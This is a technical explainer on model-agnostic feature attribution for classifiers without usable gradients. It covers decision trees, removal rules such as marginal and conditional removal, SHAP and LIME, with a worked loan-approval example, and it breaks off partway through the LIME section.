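# Explaining Non-Differentiable Black-Box Classifiers with Model-Agnostic Attribution

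## When does a classifier have no usable gradient, and what can queries show instead?

A classifier is a function that assigns a description of something to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, a spam filter sorts emails into spam and not spam, and a lender's program sorts loan applications into approve and reject. The pieces of the description, such as an applicant's income or the presence of the word "prize" in an email, are its features. Most classifiers learn from labelled examples, and many become so complicated that nobody can tell from their parameters why they made a decision. One response is feature attribution, which produces a list of numbers, one per feature, for how much each contributed to one output. Researchers call this list, or attribution, local because it concerns a single decision rather than the classifier's behaviour over a whole dataset.

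Classifiers differ in how much information they return. *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010) defines a classifier as a mapping from the features to one number between 0 and 1 for each class. These numbers are scores if they are graded, such as 0.83 for "approve" and 0.17 for "reject", and a hard label if one class gets a 1 and all the others get a 0. Many systems compute a score internally and then apply a cut-off, so 0.51 and 0.99 both come out as "approve".

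### Why attribution usually starts from the gradient

In a linear model the score is a weighted sum of the features, and the weights already show how strongly the score responds to each one. For a curved function the nearest equivalent is the gradient, the list of the function's slopes at one point. The slope for feature $j$ is the limit of a difference quotient:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j} = \lim_{h \to 0} \frac{f(x_1,\ldots,x_j+h,\ldots,x_d) - f(x)}{h}$$

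*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) explains an image classifier using its gradient. Close to a particular image, a neural network's score is approximately $w^T x + b$, where $w$ is the gradient, so each pixel gets a weight as it would in a linear model. Backpropagation, which is also used to train the network, computes all of these weights in a single pass, however many pixels there are. *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, 2009) had already defined an explanation as the gradient of the class probability. The sign of each entry shows whether increasing that feature raises or lowers the probability, and the size shows how strongly.

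All this assumes that the output responds to tiny changes in a feature, that the feature can change by a tiny amount, and that whoever wants the explanation has access to the model's internals. Many working classifiers fail at least one of these conditions.

### Four cases without a usable gradient

A decision tree passes an input through a series of tests, such as whether income is below 30,000, until the input reaches a leaf, which holds the output. Every input that reaches the same leaf gets the same output, so the function is piecewise constant. Its slope is zero within each region and undefined at the boundaries between regions. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) analyze this example. A randomly drawn input has a gradient of zero with probability 1. They prove that this zero does not narrow down what the tree predicts on any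 finite sample of other inputs, although it does rule out trees with a boundary at that exact point.

Combining many trees does not produce a usable gradient. A random forest combines its trees' votes, and a boosted ensemble adds up trees that each correct the errors of the ones before. Both still compute functions that are constant on each of finitely many boxes, as *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) points out. Adding trees only makes the steps smaller and more numerous. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the majority label of the closest training examples, is flat until the set of neighbours changes. A rule list, in which the first if-then rule that holds determines the output, is flat until a different rule applies. Random forests are widely used in healthcare, law, finance and security, among other fields, according to *Optimizing Local Explanations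 in Private Tree Ensembles* (2026).

When the gradient is zero, a larger change to the input can still show how a feature affects the output. Suppose a tree has a single income threshold at 30,000 and the applicant earns 42,000. Lowering the income by 1,000 changes nothing, but lowering it by 15,000 crosses the threshold and changes the output. For this reason, Scholbeck, Casalicchio and colleagues (2022), in *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions*, recommend reporting the difference in output after a step of meaningful size instead of a derivative. They also warn that a large step can produce a combination of values unlike anything in the training data, where the model's output may be unreliable.

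Someone with access to the tree itself can also estimate a gradient from its splits. In *Regression Trees Know Calculus*, Wycoff (2024) takes the difference between the mean outputs on the two sides of a split and divides it by half the width of the region being split. As the data grow, this estimate converges to the gradient of the smooth function that the tree approximates, so using it is not quite the same as explaining the tree.

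Other classifiers contain a discrete step. A program might convert an age of 34 into the band "30–39" before passing it to a neural network. Even if the network is smooth, the slope with respect to age is zero, because a small change in age leaves the band unchanged. Tokenising, which cuts a text into units from a fixed vocabulary and gives each unit a number, allows no small changes at all, because the numbers are arbitrary labels and token 4,017 need not resemble token 4,016. With access to the internals, one can differentiate with respect to the vectors that represent the tokens, but this gives slopes for the vectors' coordinates, and readers want an explanation in terms of words. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) avoids this problem by treating each word as present or absent, whatever features the classifier uses internally.

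Outsiders can reach some smooth models only through an interface. The owner could compute the gradient, but everyone else can only send inputs and read outputs. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of COMPAS, a proprietary score for the risk that an offender will commit another crime. The survey also cites a comparison of 500,000 credit records, in which 29% of consumers received scores that differed by at least fifty points among three major US credit bureaus. The comparison needed only the outputs, so it could reveal that the bureaus disagreed but not why. Because the obstacle is commercial rather than mathematical, outsiders may still be able to estimate slopes by making small changes to the inputs, if the interface returns precise scores.

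A service that returns only a hard label provides no usable gradient either. Whatever happens inside, its output is 0 or 1 and is flat everywhere except at the boundary between classes. Baehrens and colleagues tried to recover a gradient by fitting a smooth model to a classifier's labels and differentiating that model. In an illustration with a support vector machine, the smooth model that matched the labels best was also flat away from the boundary, so its gradient there was zero. Heavier smoothing produced gradients that pointed towards the boundary, but the model then followed the classifier less closely. Later methods for hard labels search for the places where the label changes.

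One classifier can fit several of these cases. A boosted-tree credit model that bins its inputs, runs on a lender's server and returns "approve" or "reject" fits all of them except the smooth-model case.

### Explaining by query

In every case, one can still query the classifier by sending it one input and observing the output. A perturbation is a changed copy of the input, and perturbation-based methods build an attribution by querying many of these copies and recording how the output changes. A method that needs only queries is model-agnostic, since it runs the same way on a forest, a neural network or a hand-written rule. For the purposes of explanation, a classifier is a black box to anyone who can only query it, even if its owner fully understands it. Štrumbelj and Kononenko give a practical reason to want such methods even when the model is open. A hospital or bank that replaces its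 classifier with a better one of a different type can keep the explanation tool its staff already know.

The drawback is the number of queries. Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 perturbed copies to explain one prediction. This took under three seconds on a laptop for a random forest of 1,000 trees, and around ten minutes for Google's Inception image network. If a service charges for each call, 5,000 calls per decision may be too expensive, so the query budget, meaning the number of queries available for a single explanation, matters as much as the method.

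### A loan classifier with eight possible inputs

A very small classifier lets the reader check every number by hand. It takes three features, each written as 1 for yes or 0 for no, and approves a loan (output 1) if the applicant has no recent default and has a steady income, low debt, or both. The applicant in this example has all three features. Setting a feature to 0 removes it.

| Features present | Input (no recent default, steady income, low debt) | Output |
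|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| Low debt | (0, 0, 1) | 0 |
| Steady income | (0, 1, 0) | 0 |
| Steady income and low debt | (0, 1, 1) | 0 |
| No recent default | (1, 0, 0) | 0 |
| No recent default and low debt | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| No recent default and steady income | (1, 1, 0) | 1 |
| All three | (1, 1, 1) | 1 |

The applicant's row is the last one. The classifier has no gradient there because no inputs exist between 0 and 1, so the $h$ in the difference quotient cannot shrink. Writing the rule as a smooth formula does not solve this, because formulas that agree on all eight rows can have different gradients. With $a$ for no recent default, $b$ for steady income and $c$ for low debt, the expression $a(b + c - bc)$ agrees with all eight rows, and its gradient at (1, 1, 1) is (1, 0, 0). Adding $5b(b-1)$ changes none of the eight values, since the term is zero whenever $b$ is 0 or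 1, but it changes the gradient to (1, 5, 0). Replacing the 5 with another number can give steady income any slope. Günther and colleagues prove a similar general result. If the function could be any polynomial, knowing its gradient at one point does not constrain its predictions on any finite sample of other points.

Queries are more informative than the gradient here. Removing "no recent default" changes the output from 1 to 0, while removing only steady income or only low debt leaves it at 1. Testing one feature at a time therefore gives all the credit to default history and none to the other two features. But removing steady income and low debt together also changes the output to 0, because either one is enough for approval when there is no recent default.

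Štrumbelj and Kononenko illustrate this failure with an even smaller case, the expression (1 OR 1). The answer is still 1 if either value is hidden, so hiding one value at a time wrongly makes both seem irrelevant. They instead consider every subset of the values. With both values hidden and each equally likely to be 0 or 1, the answer is 1 with probability 3/4. Knowing both raises this probability to 1. The two values have identical roles, so each gets half of the 1/4 increase, or 1/8.

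Looking at every subset is easy here, since eight queries exhaust the classifier. Twenty yes-or-no features would already need more than a million.

### The classifier and the world

An attribution describes the classifier, not cause and effect in the world outside it. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, count confusion between the two as a major source of misreadings in high-stakes settings. In the loan example, the query with steady income removed returns "approve", so the applicant might conclude that losing a job would do no harm. But somebody who loses a job may well run up debts, and the classifier rejects an applicant with neither a steady income nor low debt. The query changed one feature and held the others fixed, which seldom happens in life. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, make the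 same distinction, explaining that replacing feature values at random intervenes on the model's inputs and not on the things those inputs represent.

Sometimes users need to see that a classifier relies on features unrelated to the subject it classifies. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to separate newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it reached 94% accuracy on held-out posts. Their attributions gave weight to words such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. These words have nothing to do with atheism, but the attributions correctly showed that the classifier relied on them, which was a good reason not to trust it.

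### From hiding one feature to SHAP

Štrumbelj and Kononenko used their (1 OR 1) example to criticize two earlier general-purpose methods that perturbed one feature at a time, one of them by Kononenko and Robnik-Šikonja. They replaced the single difference in output with the Shapley value, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of cooperation among players. For a classifier, a feature's Shapley value is its average contribution over all orders in which the features can be added. They estimated it by sampling, which avoided enumerating every subset of features and also avoided the retraining that an earlier version of their method had required.

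Image researchers arrived at perturbation separately. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the network's output at each position, a technique now called occlusion. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face sharply lowered the probability of "Pomeranian", and the most probable label became "tennis ball" while the ball stayed visible. Zeiler and Fergus had full access to the network and could have computed gradients, but occlusion uses only the network's outputs, so it works unchanged on a network that can only be queried through an interface.

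LIME, introduced by Ribeiro and colleagues in 2016, hides random groups of an input's features and fits a linear model to the classifier's outputs, giving more weight to altered copies closer to the original. This linear model is called a local surrogate, and its coefficients are the attribution. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) showed that LIME and five other methods all produce additive explanations, which consist of a constant plus one number for each feature present. They then proved that, for a given definition of an absent feature, only the Shapley values satisfy three properties they considered desirable. They called the result SHAP and gave a way to estimate it by regression from queries alone.

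The same paper has faster versions for models whose structure is known. For a linear model with independent features, each SHAP value is the weight times the difference between the feature's value and its average. For tree ensembles, later algorithms compute exact values quickly. Chen and colleagues note that model-specific methods are much faster, while model-agnostic ones work on any model but have sampling noise. Model-specific methods are therefore the better choice when the trees are available. Query-only methods are useful when the model's internals are inaccessible, or when the model is a mixture that no special algorithm covers.

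By 2020 there were many of these methods, and they differed less than their names suggested. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) sorted 26 of them by three choices: how to remove a feature, which behaviour of the model to measure, and how to summarize each feature's influence from the measurements. The choice of how to remove a feature seemed harmless in the loan example, because a 0 meant that the applicant lacked the feature, but an income of 42,000 has no obvious "off" value.

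## What does it mean to remove a feature from an input?

One way to test how much an income of 42,000 mattered to a lender's classifier is to remove the income and see whether the output changes. Most classifiers need a value for every feature, so the income has to be replaced. Replacing it with 0 is not the same as leaving it out, because 0 describes an applicant who earns nothing. The rule for choosing the replacement, called the removal rule, can change the attribution even when the classifier and the applicant stay the same.

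The first version of Štrumbelj and Kononenko's method trained a separate classifier on every subset of the features, so it did not need replacement values for the removed features. But this approach requires the training data, and the resulting explanation describes the new classifiers instead of the one that made the decision. Someone who can only query the original classifier has to choose replacement values.

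### The three choices behind a removal method

In the scheme of Covert and colleagues, a method must specify two things besides how it removes features. The first is which output to track. Most methods that explain single decisions track the score of one class, so the attribution shows which features raised or lowered that score. Some track the loss, which measures how far the prediction is from the true label, so a feature gets a higher attribution if it makes the prediction more accurate. Averaging the loss over a dataset gives a global measure of importance.

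A method must also condense the effects of many removals into one number per feature. Occlusion removes one image region at a time, whereas SHAP averages a feature's effect over all orders of adding features. Any removal rule can be combined with any output and any summary, and Covert and colleagues built more than 60 new methods from existing parts and compared them.

The cheapest summary is leave-one-out, which removes one feature at a time:

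$$\text{attribution}_i = f(x) - f(x \text{ with feature } i \text{ removed})$$

For the approved applicant in the loan example, who has all three features, leave-one-out takes four queries, one for the original input and one for each removal. It gives default history a score of 1 and gives income and debt scores of 0, because steady income and low debt can substitute for each other.

The problem is in the summary, and a different removal rule would not fix it, because the classifier approves any income value as long as the applicant keeps a clean default history and low debt. Starting with all three features removed and adding each one back on its own gives every feature 0, including default history, because no single feature is enough for approval. A summary that credits income and debt must include larger groups of removals, which requires an output for every combination of features.

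### Three ways to fill the gap

The features that remain after a removal form a coalition, written $S$. A mask records the same information as a list of ones and zeros. If the features are ordered as default history, income, and debt, the mask (1, 0, 1) keeps default history and debt and removes income. The value function $v(S)$ gives the classifier's output, or its average output, when only the features in $S$ remain. We write $x_S$ for the applicant's values on the features in $S$, and $\bar S$ for the set of removed features.

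The simplest rule takes every replacement from one fixed reference input $r$, called a baseline:

$$v(S) = f(x_S, r_{\bar S})$$

This takes one query per coalition and needs no data beyond $r$. It assumes that the values in $r$ can represent absence. The loan example has so far used (0, 0, 0) as $r$. If the reference were instead an applicant with a recent default, a steady income and low debt, $r$ would be (0, 1, 1), and removing the steady income would replace a 1 with a 1. A feature whose value matches its value in $r$ always receives no credit, however much the classifier depends on it.

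The usual baseline for images is grey. Yi, Kim and colleagues (2020) object in *Information-Theoretic Visual Explanation for Black-Box Classifiers* that a grey pixel indicates the colour grey, not a lack of information. Black may be a fair choice for handwritten digits on a black background, but photographs have no such neutral colour.

Marginal removal, also called interventional removal, replaces the single reference with a set of inputs called the background data:

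$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\right]$$

Here $X$ is a random row of the background data, which does not need labels. In practice, one can take 100 past applicants, for example, replace their values on the kept features with those of the applicant in question, and average the classifier's outputs. This takes 100 queries per coalition. The method ignores any relation between the kept features and the replaced ones, but it preserves relations among the replaced features because their values come from the same row. A variant called the product of marginals draws each replaced feature from a separate row, so it breaks those relations too.

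Conditional removal keeps that relation. It fills the gap with values that are likely given the kept features:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\right]$$

If the applicant's income of 42,000 is kept and the debt is removed, the replacement debts come from people who earn about 42,000. This requires knowing how the missing features vary given the kept ones, for every possible set of kept features, and real data are seldom enough to determine that directly. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) shows that using only exact matches from the training data can give every feature the same attribution, whatever the classifier computes. This happens when none of the applicant's values occurs anywhere else in the data. Keeping any one feature then leaves the applicant as the only match, so the first feature in each order gets all the credit, and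 averaging over all orders gives every feature an equal share. Accepting near matches avoids this, but in the paper's experiments the attributions changed with how near a match had to be.

The alternative is to fit a second model to the data and draw replacement values for the removed feature from it. Researchers have used Gaussian distributions and neural networks for this, and *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses large models pretrained on tables. Any errors in this second model end up in the explanation.

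Covert and colleagues also require that the value function not depend on the values of the removed features, and some popular techniques fail this requirement. Blurring part of a photograph leaves large shapes such as mountains recognizable, so some of the information remains. LIME's rule for tabular data draws a replacement that must differ from the original value, so the replacement still depends on the original.

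### Two flags that always agree

Marginal and conditional removal agree in general only when the features are independent of one another, as Sarpong and Commey note. A case with two features shows how far apart they can be. Suppose a classifier reads only a default flag and approves when it is 1. The input also contains a postcode flag, which the classifier ignores. In the data the two flags always agree, and each value has probability one half. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, analyze exactly this function, without the lending story. For an applicant with both flags set to 1, the value functions are:

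| Features kept | Marginal removal | Conditional removal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Default flag | 1 | 1 |
| Postcode flag | 1/2 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The rules differ only when the postcode flag is the only feature kept. Marginal removal draws the default flag from everyone, so half the queries return a rejection. Conditional removal draws it only from people whose postcode flag is 1. They all have a default flag of 1, so every query returns an approval.

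The Shapley value averages a feature's contribution over the two possible orders of adding the features. Under marginal removal, the default flag raises the output by 1/2 whether it comes first or second, and the postcode flag never changes the output, so the attributions are (1/2, 0). Under conditional removal, the flag that comes first adds 1/2 and the other adds nothing, because the first flag already determines the second. Each flag comes first in one of the two orders, so the attributions are (1/4, 1/4). Both pairs add up to 1/2, the difference between this applicant's output and the average output.

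### The argument for describing the model alone

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional removal and used marginal removal as an approximation that was easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues argue that the approximation was right all along and the definition wrong. They separate a property of a person from the number that goes into the program. A person's default history and postcode may be linked in all sorts of ways. Inside the program, however, the inputs are causes and the output is their effect, and one can set any input without touching the others. Fixing the inputs in $S$ and letting the rest vary as they usually do gives the marginal average:

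$$\mathbb{E}\left[Y \mid do(X_S = x_S)\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\right]$$

The $do$ means that someone sets the value rather than observes it. The formula holds regardless of the causal relationships among the features in the outside world. Conditional removal instead relies on observation, so it gives the postcode flag an attribution of 1/4 for a decision that the flag cannot affect.

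Sundararajan and Najmi describe how this could mislead an audit. Even if a classifier ignores a feature it is forbidden to use, a conditional attribution may suggest that the classifier is sensitive to it. They found this effect in a linear model of diabetes progression. The model ignored seven of its ten features, but conditional removal gave those seven non-zero attributions.

Defenders of conditional removal reply that marginal removal distinguishes between models whose differences affect nobody. A second classifier that reads only the postcode flag would treat every real applicant exactly as the first does, but its marginal attributions would be (0, 1/2) instead of (1/2, 0). Conditional removal gives both classifiers (1/4, 1/4). *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) argues more generally that two models that agree on all realistic data always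 get the same conditional attributions but can get different marginal ones.

Credit for an unused feature can be informative. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a linear model to predict death within five years from four features of 25,535 people in a US health survey, leaving out body mass index. Under conditional removal, body mass index still received credit because it correlates with features the model did use, and those features' shares of the credit shrank. Chen and colleagues suggest that this could reveal indirect reliance on a sensitive feature that developers had excluded, although they concede that an ordinary correlation analysis could do the same. An auditor still has a problem, because an attribution of 1/4 for postcode fits both flag classifiers and a law might permit only one of them.

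### Inputs unlike any in the training data

The marginal calculation for the two flags relies on a query with the postcode flag at 1 and the default flag at 0, a combination no applicant has. A handwritten rule still has a well-defined output for this query, but most classifiers learn from examples, and training fits them only to those examples. A decision tree could learn to split on either flag with perfect accuracy. An arbitrary tie-break would then determine how it treats mismatched flags, and so whether the attribution is (1/2, 0) or (0, 1/2).

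*Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) studies this problem in permutation importance, which shuffles one feature's values among the rows of a dataset and measures how much the loss rises. In Covert and colleagues' scheme, this is marginal removal of one feature at a time, with the loss over the dataset as the output. If a model uses both sex and pregnancy status, shuffling pregnancy status makes men as likely as women to be recorded as pregnant.

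To measure the effect, Hooker and Mentch simulated an outcome that was a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise. Five features had a weight of 1, and two of these had a correlation of 0.9. The feature rankings were correct for linear models trained on the data. For random forests and neural networks, the correlated pair ranked above the other three features of equal weight, and often above a feature with a weight of 1.2.

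A simpler simulation, in which the outcome depended on one feature but not on a second, correlated feature, shows why forests go wrong. On a plot of the two features, the data lie along a diagonal, and the corners where one feature is high and the other low are empty. Each leaf of a tree covers a rectangle and outputs the average outcome of the training examples inside it. A leaf that covers an empty corner must also extend to some data, which comes from one end of the diagonal or the other depending on which feature the tree split on. The forest's output in these corners therefore varies with the irrelevant feature, and shuffling that feature moves many queries into them. Neural networks have a different weakness. When Hooker and Mentch trained 100 of them on such data, their outputs differed from one another far more away from the diagonal than along it.

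*Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) repeated the ten-feature test. Its random forests again exaggerated the importance of the correlated pair, but its neural networks did not. Hooker and Mentch had expected the correlated features to rank equally with the others of the same weight. Borgonovo and colleagues instead computed their benchmark by conditional removal, which lowers the importance of each correlated feature from 0.167 to 0.033 because each mostly repeats the other. The forests' exaggeration is an error by either benchmark, but the size of the error depends on which removal rule one prefers.

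The same problem can badly distort the explanation of a single prediction. Borgonovo and colleagues fitted a linear regression with interaction terms to Boston house values, which average about 22.5 on the dataset's scale. The model was accurate on held-out houses. For one house it predicted 6.0, and SHAP credited the tax rate with 448. For some of the spliced inputs used to compute that figure, the model predicted around −1,000. A random forest trained on the same data was affected little. A forest averages values from its training data, so its predictions cannot leave their range, while the regression's interaction terms multiply features and can become arbitrarily large for an odd combination. The harm therefore depends on the model as well as on the correlations, and someone with only query access may not know what kind of model they are querying.

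Frye and colleagues tested explanations of individual decisions against a known answer. They generated 10,000 points, each with a hidden value of 0 or 1 and 20 features that were noisy readings of that value. In 1% of the points, the outliers, the first five features followed the opposite value. An isolation forest, a tree-based method for detecting unusual inputs, found the outliers with perfect accuracy. A correct explanation of an outlier should therefore give its five largest attributions to those five features. Explanations using marginal removal failed this test for a quarter of the outliers at the lowest noise level and two-thirds at the highest. Conditional removal had a far lower error rate at every noise level.

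The splicing caused this. Combining features from a point with a hidden 0 and a point with a hidden 1 creates an outlier, so the calculation kept producing the kind of point it was meant to explain. Conditional removal had an advantage in this test that it rarely has elsewhere, because Frye and colleagues had designed the data and could draw replacements from the exact distribution.

Images have a similar problem. Yi and colleagues tested a network that labelled a photograph of a bird "ptarmigan" with a probability of 0.44. Replacing the bird with Gaussian noise lowered the probability to 0.19, but doing the same to a patch of background lowered it to 0.16. By this measure, the background matters more than the bird. When they instead filled the background patch with plausible pixels from a generative model trained on photographs, the probability hardly changed.

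Reliance on unrealistic inputs also makes it possible for someone to produce a misleading explanation deliberately, as Frye and colleagues point out.

Supporters of marginal removal answer most of these objections by arguing that the outputs for odd inputs are real outputs of the program, so a description of the program should include any strange behavior there. This is convincing for someone debugging the software. It is much less convincing for someone who wants to know why a particular house got a low valuation, because an attribution of 448 for a prediction of 6.0 doesn't help them.

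### Matching the rule to the question

Chen and colleagues argue that neither rule is right in general. A rejected loan applicant wants to know what to change, so the explanation should describe the lender's model. They trained a model to predict defaults on loans from the peer-to-peer site LendingClub, ranked each applicant's features by attribution, and set the top features to their average values one after another. The marginal ranking reduced the predicted risk much faster than the conditional one. This result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features to get the log odds of default. In such a model, a feature's marginal attribution equals the change in log odds from setting that feature to its average, so the test measured almost the same quantity that produced the ranking. The test does confirm that conditional attributions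 are a poor guide to which features will change the model's output, since they give some credit to features with little or no weight.

In their second example, a biologist uses a model to find the genes behind a drug response and is interested in the disease rather than the model itself. Chen and colleagues took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a lasso regression, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the others. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes than the marginal ranking because it also gave credit to genes that the lasso had ignored. When they used a regression that spreads its weights across correlated genes, marginal attributions shared the credit too. Changing the model can therefore have some of the same effect as changing the removal rule, but only for people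 who train the model themselves.

Other evidence also suggests that conditional removal measures what features reveal about the outcome. Covert and colleagues argue that, if the output is treated as a probability, averaging over the conditional distribution is the only removal rule consistent with the standard axioms of probability. Frye and colleagues tested the idea on survey data about drug use. They trained a random forest to predict from ten yes-or-no answers whether a person had taken LSD, then trained 1,024 more forests, one for every subset of the answers. The average gain in accuracy from adding each answer matched the original forest's conditional attributions, but not those from Tree SHAP, a fast algorithm for tree models. In its original form, Tree SHAP handles a removed feature by weighting each branch by the number of training examples that took it. Covert and colleagues describe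 this as a rough approximation to conditional removal, but in this test its results were closer to the marginal attributions.

Researchers still disagree about which removal rule is standard. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* calls the conditional version standard, while the SHAP software, according to Covert and colleagues, uses marginal removal by default. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) agrees with Chen and colleagues that the choice depends on the question being asked, and treats unrealistic inputs as a drawback when the question is which features carry information. It also notes that two current packages for conditional importance, shapr and xplainfi, do not provide confidence intervals with established guarantees, so their users cannot easily tell a real difference from estimation error. Cruder rules may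 be easier to understand. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts rated attributions based on the product of marginals the clearest, although that variant produces the most unrealistic inputs.

Both rules can misattribute effects when one feature causes another. Suppose that losing a steady income leads people into debt. Marginal removal misses the part of income's effect that passes through debt, because it draws the debt without regard to the income. Conditional removal includes that part, but it also credits debt with income's effect, because keeping the applicant's debt changes which incomes are likely to be drawn. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026) describes both problems and reviews causal alternatives, some of which average only over orders in which causes come before their effects. These alternatives require a diagram of which features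 cause which, and querying the classifier cannot provide one.

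## How does LIME fit a simple model around one prediction?

A removal rule determines what the classifier outputs when some features are removed, but an attribution method must still convert those outputs into one number per feature. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) fits a linear model, called a local surrogate, to the classifier's outputs on perturbed copies of the input and takes the numbers from that model. In *Which LIME should I trust?*, Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025) counted more than 21,000 papers that had cited LIME by January 2025.

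### The steps for a table of features

Suppose a lender's classifier returns a probability of approval, and an applicant earns 42,000. LIME's standard software for tables first uses a dataset to divide each numerical feature into four bins at its quartiles, so that each bin holds a quarter of the records. If the income quartiles are 20,000, 30,000 and 50,000, this applicant falls in the third bin. The dataset need not be the classifier's training data, and the lime package also accepts summary statistics in place of a dataset, according to its documentation. An outsider with query access therefore still needs some idea of what typical applicants look like.

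Next, the software makes the copies. For each numerical feature in each copy, it picks one of the four bins at random, then draws a value from a bell curve cut off at the bin's edges. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), who analyze this default procedure mathematically in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, point out that it draws each feature separately, so the copies don't preserve correlations in the data. Each copy also gets a mask, with a 1 for each feature that falls in the applicant's bin and a 0 for each that doesn't. With four bins, a feature gets a 1 a quarter of the time. For a categorical feature such as occupation, the software draws values according to their frequency in the data, and a 1 means the value matches the applicant's.

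The classifier then scores every copy, which takes 5,000 queries by default. The last step fits a linear function $g$ of the masks by solving

$$\min_{g}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\pi_i\,\bigl(f(x_i)-g(z_i)\bigr)^2+\Omega(g), \qquad \pi_i=\exp\left(-\frac{k_i}{2\nu^2}\right)$$

Here $x_i$ is a copy, $z_i$ is its mask, and $k_i$ is the number of zeros in the mask. The weight $\pi_i$ is 1 for a copy that matches the applicant's bins on every feature, and it shrinks with each mismatch. The formula for the weight is called the kernel, and $\nu$ is its width. A smaller width makes the weights shrink faster.

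The term $\Omega(g)$ penalizes complicated explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues made it infinite for any model with more than $K$ non-zero coefficients, to keep the list of features short. Finding the best $K$ features exactly is too slow, so they selected $K$ features with lasso regression and then fitted the coefficients by ordinary least squares. The current package fits the coefficients with ridge regression, which pulls them all slightly towards zero, and reports ten features by default.

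A coefficient of 0.3 for income would mean that an income between 30,000 and 50,000 is associated with a score 0.3 higher than an income in the other bins. It doesn't estimate the effect of earning another 1,000. The package also returns $R^2$, the share of the variation in the classifier's outputs that the linear model reproduces. Ribeiro and colleagues recommended showing users a measure of this kind, because a classifier that is highly non-linear even close to the input may have no faithful linear explanation.

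With the default kernel width, LIME's fit is only loosely local. The documentation gives this width as $0.75\sqrt{d}$ for $d$ features, so a copy that mismatches the applicant on every feature still gets a weight of 0.41, however many features there are. Garreau and von Luxburg write the default as $\sqrt{0.75d}$, which makes the weight 0.51.

### The loan classifier as a regression

The small loan classifier needs no bins, because its features are already yes or no, and no sampling, because it has only eight possible masks. Weighting all eight equally, which amounts to an infinitely wide kernel, gives

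$$g = -0.25 + 0.75\,a + 0.25\,b + 0.25\,c$$

with $a$ for no recent default, $b$ for steady income and $c$ for low debt, as before. The coefficients are easy to check. Over the full set of masks, each one equals the average output with the feature minus the average output without it. Three of the four masks that keep "no recent default" lead to approval and none of the others do, which gives 0.75. For steady income the averages are 2/4 and 1/4, which gives 0.25, and low debt is the same.

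| Features kept | Output | Linear fit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −0.25 |
| Low debt | 0 | 0 |
| Steady income | 0 | 0 |
| Steady income, low debt | 0 | 0.25 |
| No recent default | 0 | 0.5 |
| No recent default, low debt | 1 | 0.75 |
| No recent default, steady income | 1 | 0.75 |
| All three | 1 | 1 |

The squared errors add up to 0.5. The squared deviations of the outputs from their mean of 3/8 add up to 1.875, so $R^2 = 1 - 0.5/1.875 = 0.73$.

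The missing 27% comes from interactions between features, not from noise, since the classifier always gives the same answer for the same input. Income and debt matter only if there is no recent default, and either can substitute for the other. A sum of separate effects cannot represent either relationship. The largest error is at the mask that keeps only the clean default history, where the fit gives 0.5 and the classifier rejects. In a standard analysis of variance, the three pairwise interactions and the three-way interaction each account for a quarter of the gap. More queries would not close the gap, because the regression has already used every possible input.

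Leave-one-out gave these features 1, 0 and 0. The regression gives income and debt some credit because it includes masks in which the other one is already gone. Covert and colleagues prove that an equally weighted fit over all masks always yields the Banzhaf values, another quantity from game theory. A feature's Banzhaf value is its average effect on the output over every subset of the other features. *Kernel Banzhaf* (2024) uses this equivalence to estimate the values from a sample of the subsets. Banzhaf values need not add up to the total change in output. Here they add up to 1.25, although the applicant's output is only 1 higher than the output with no features kept, and the intercept of −0.25 makes up the difference.

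Narrowing the kernel changes the coefficients. If each removed feature halves a mask's weight, they become 0.89 for default history and 0.22 each for income and debt. If each removal cuts the weight to a tenth, they become 0.99, 0.08 and 0.08. In the limit they are 1, 0 and 0, the same as the leave-one-out values, because only masks with a single removal still count. The classifier and the applicant are the same throughout, so whether a steady income appears to matter at all depends on the kernel width, which most users never change.

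### What a linear fit to a step function measures

With a wide kernel, Garreau and von Luxburg's formula for a coefficient, after a little rearranging, is

$$\beta_j = \mathbb{E}[f \mid \text{feature } j \text{ in the applicant's bin}] - \mathbb{E}[f \mid \text{feature } j \text{ in another bin}]$$

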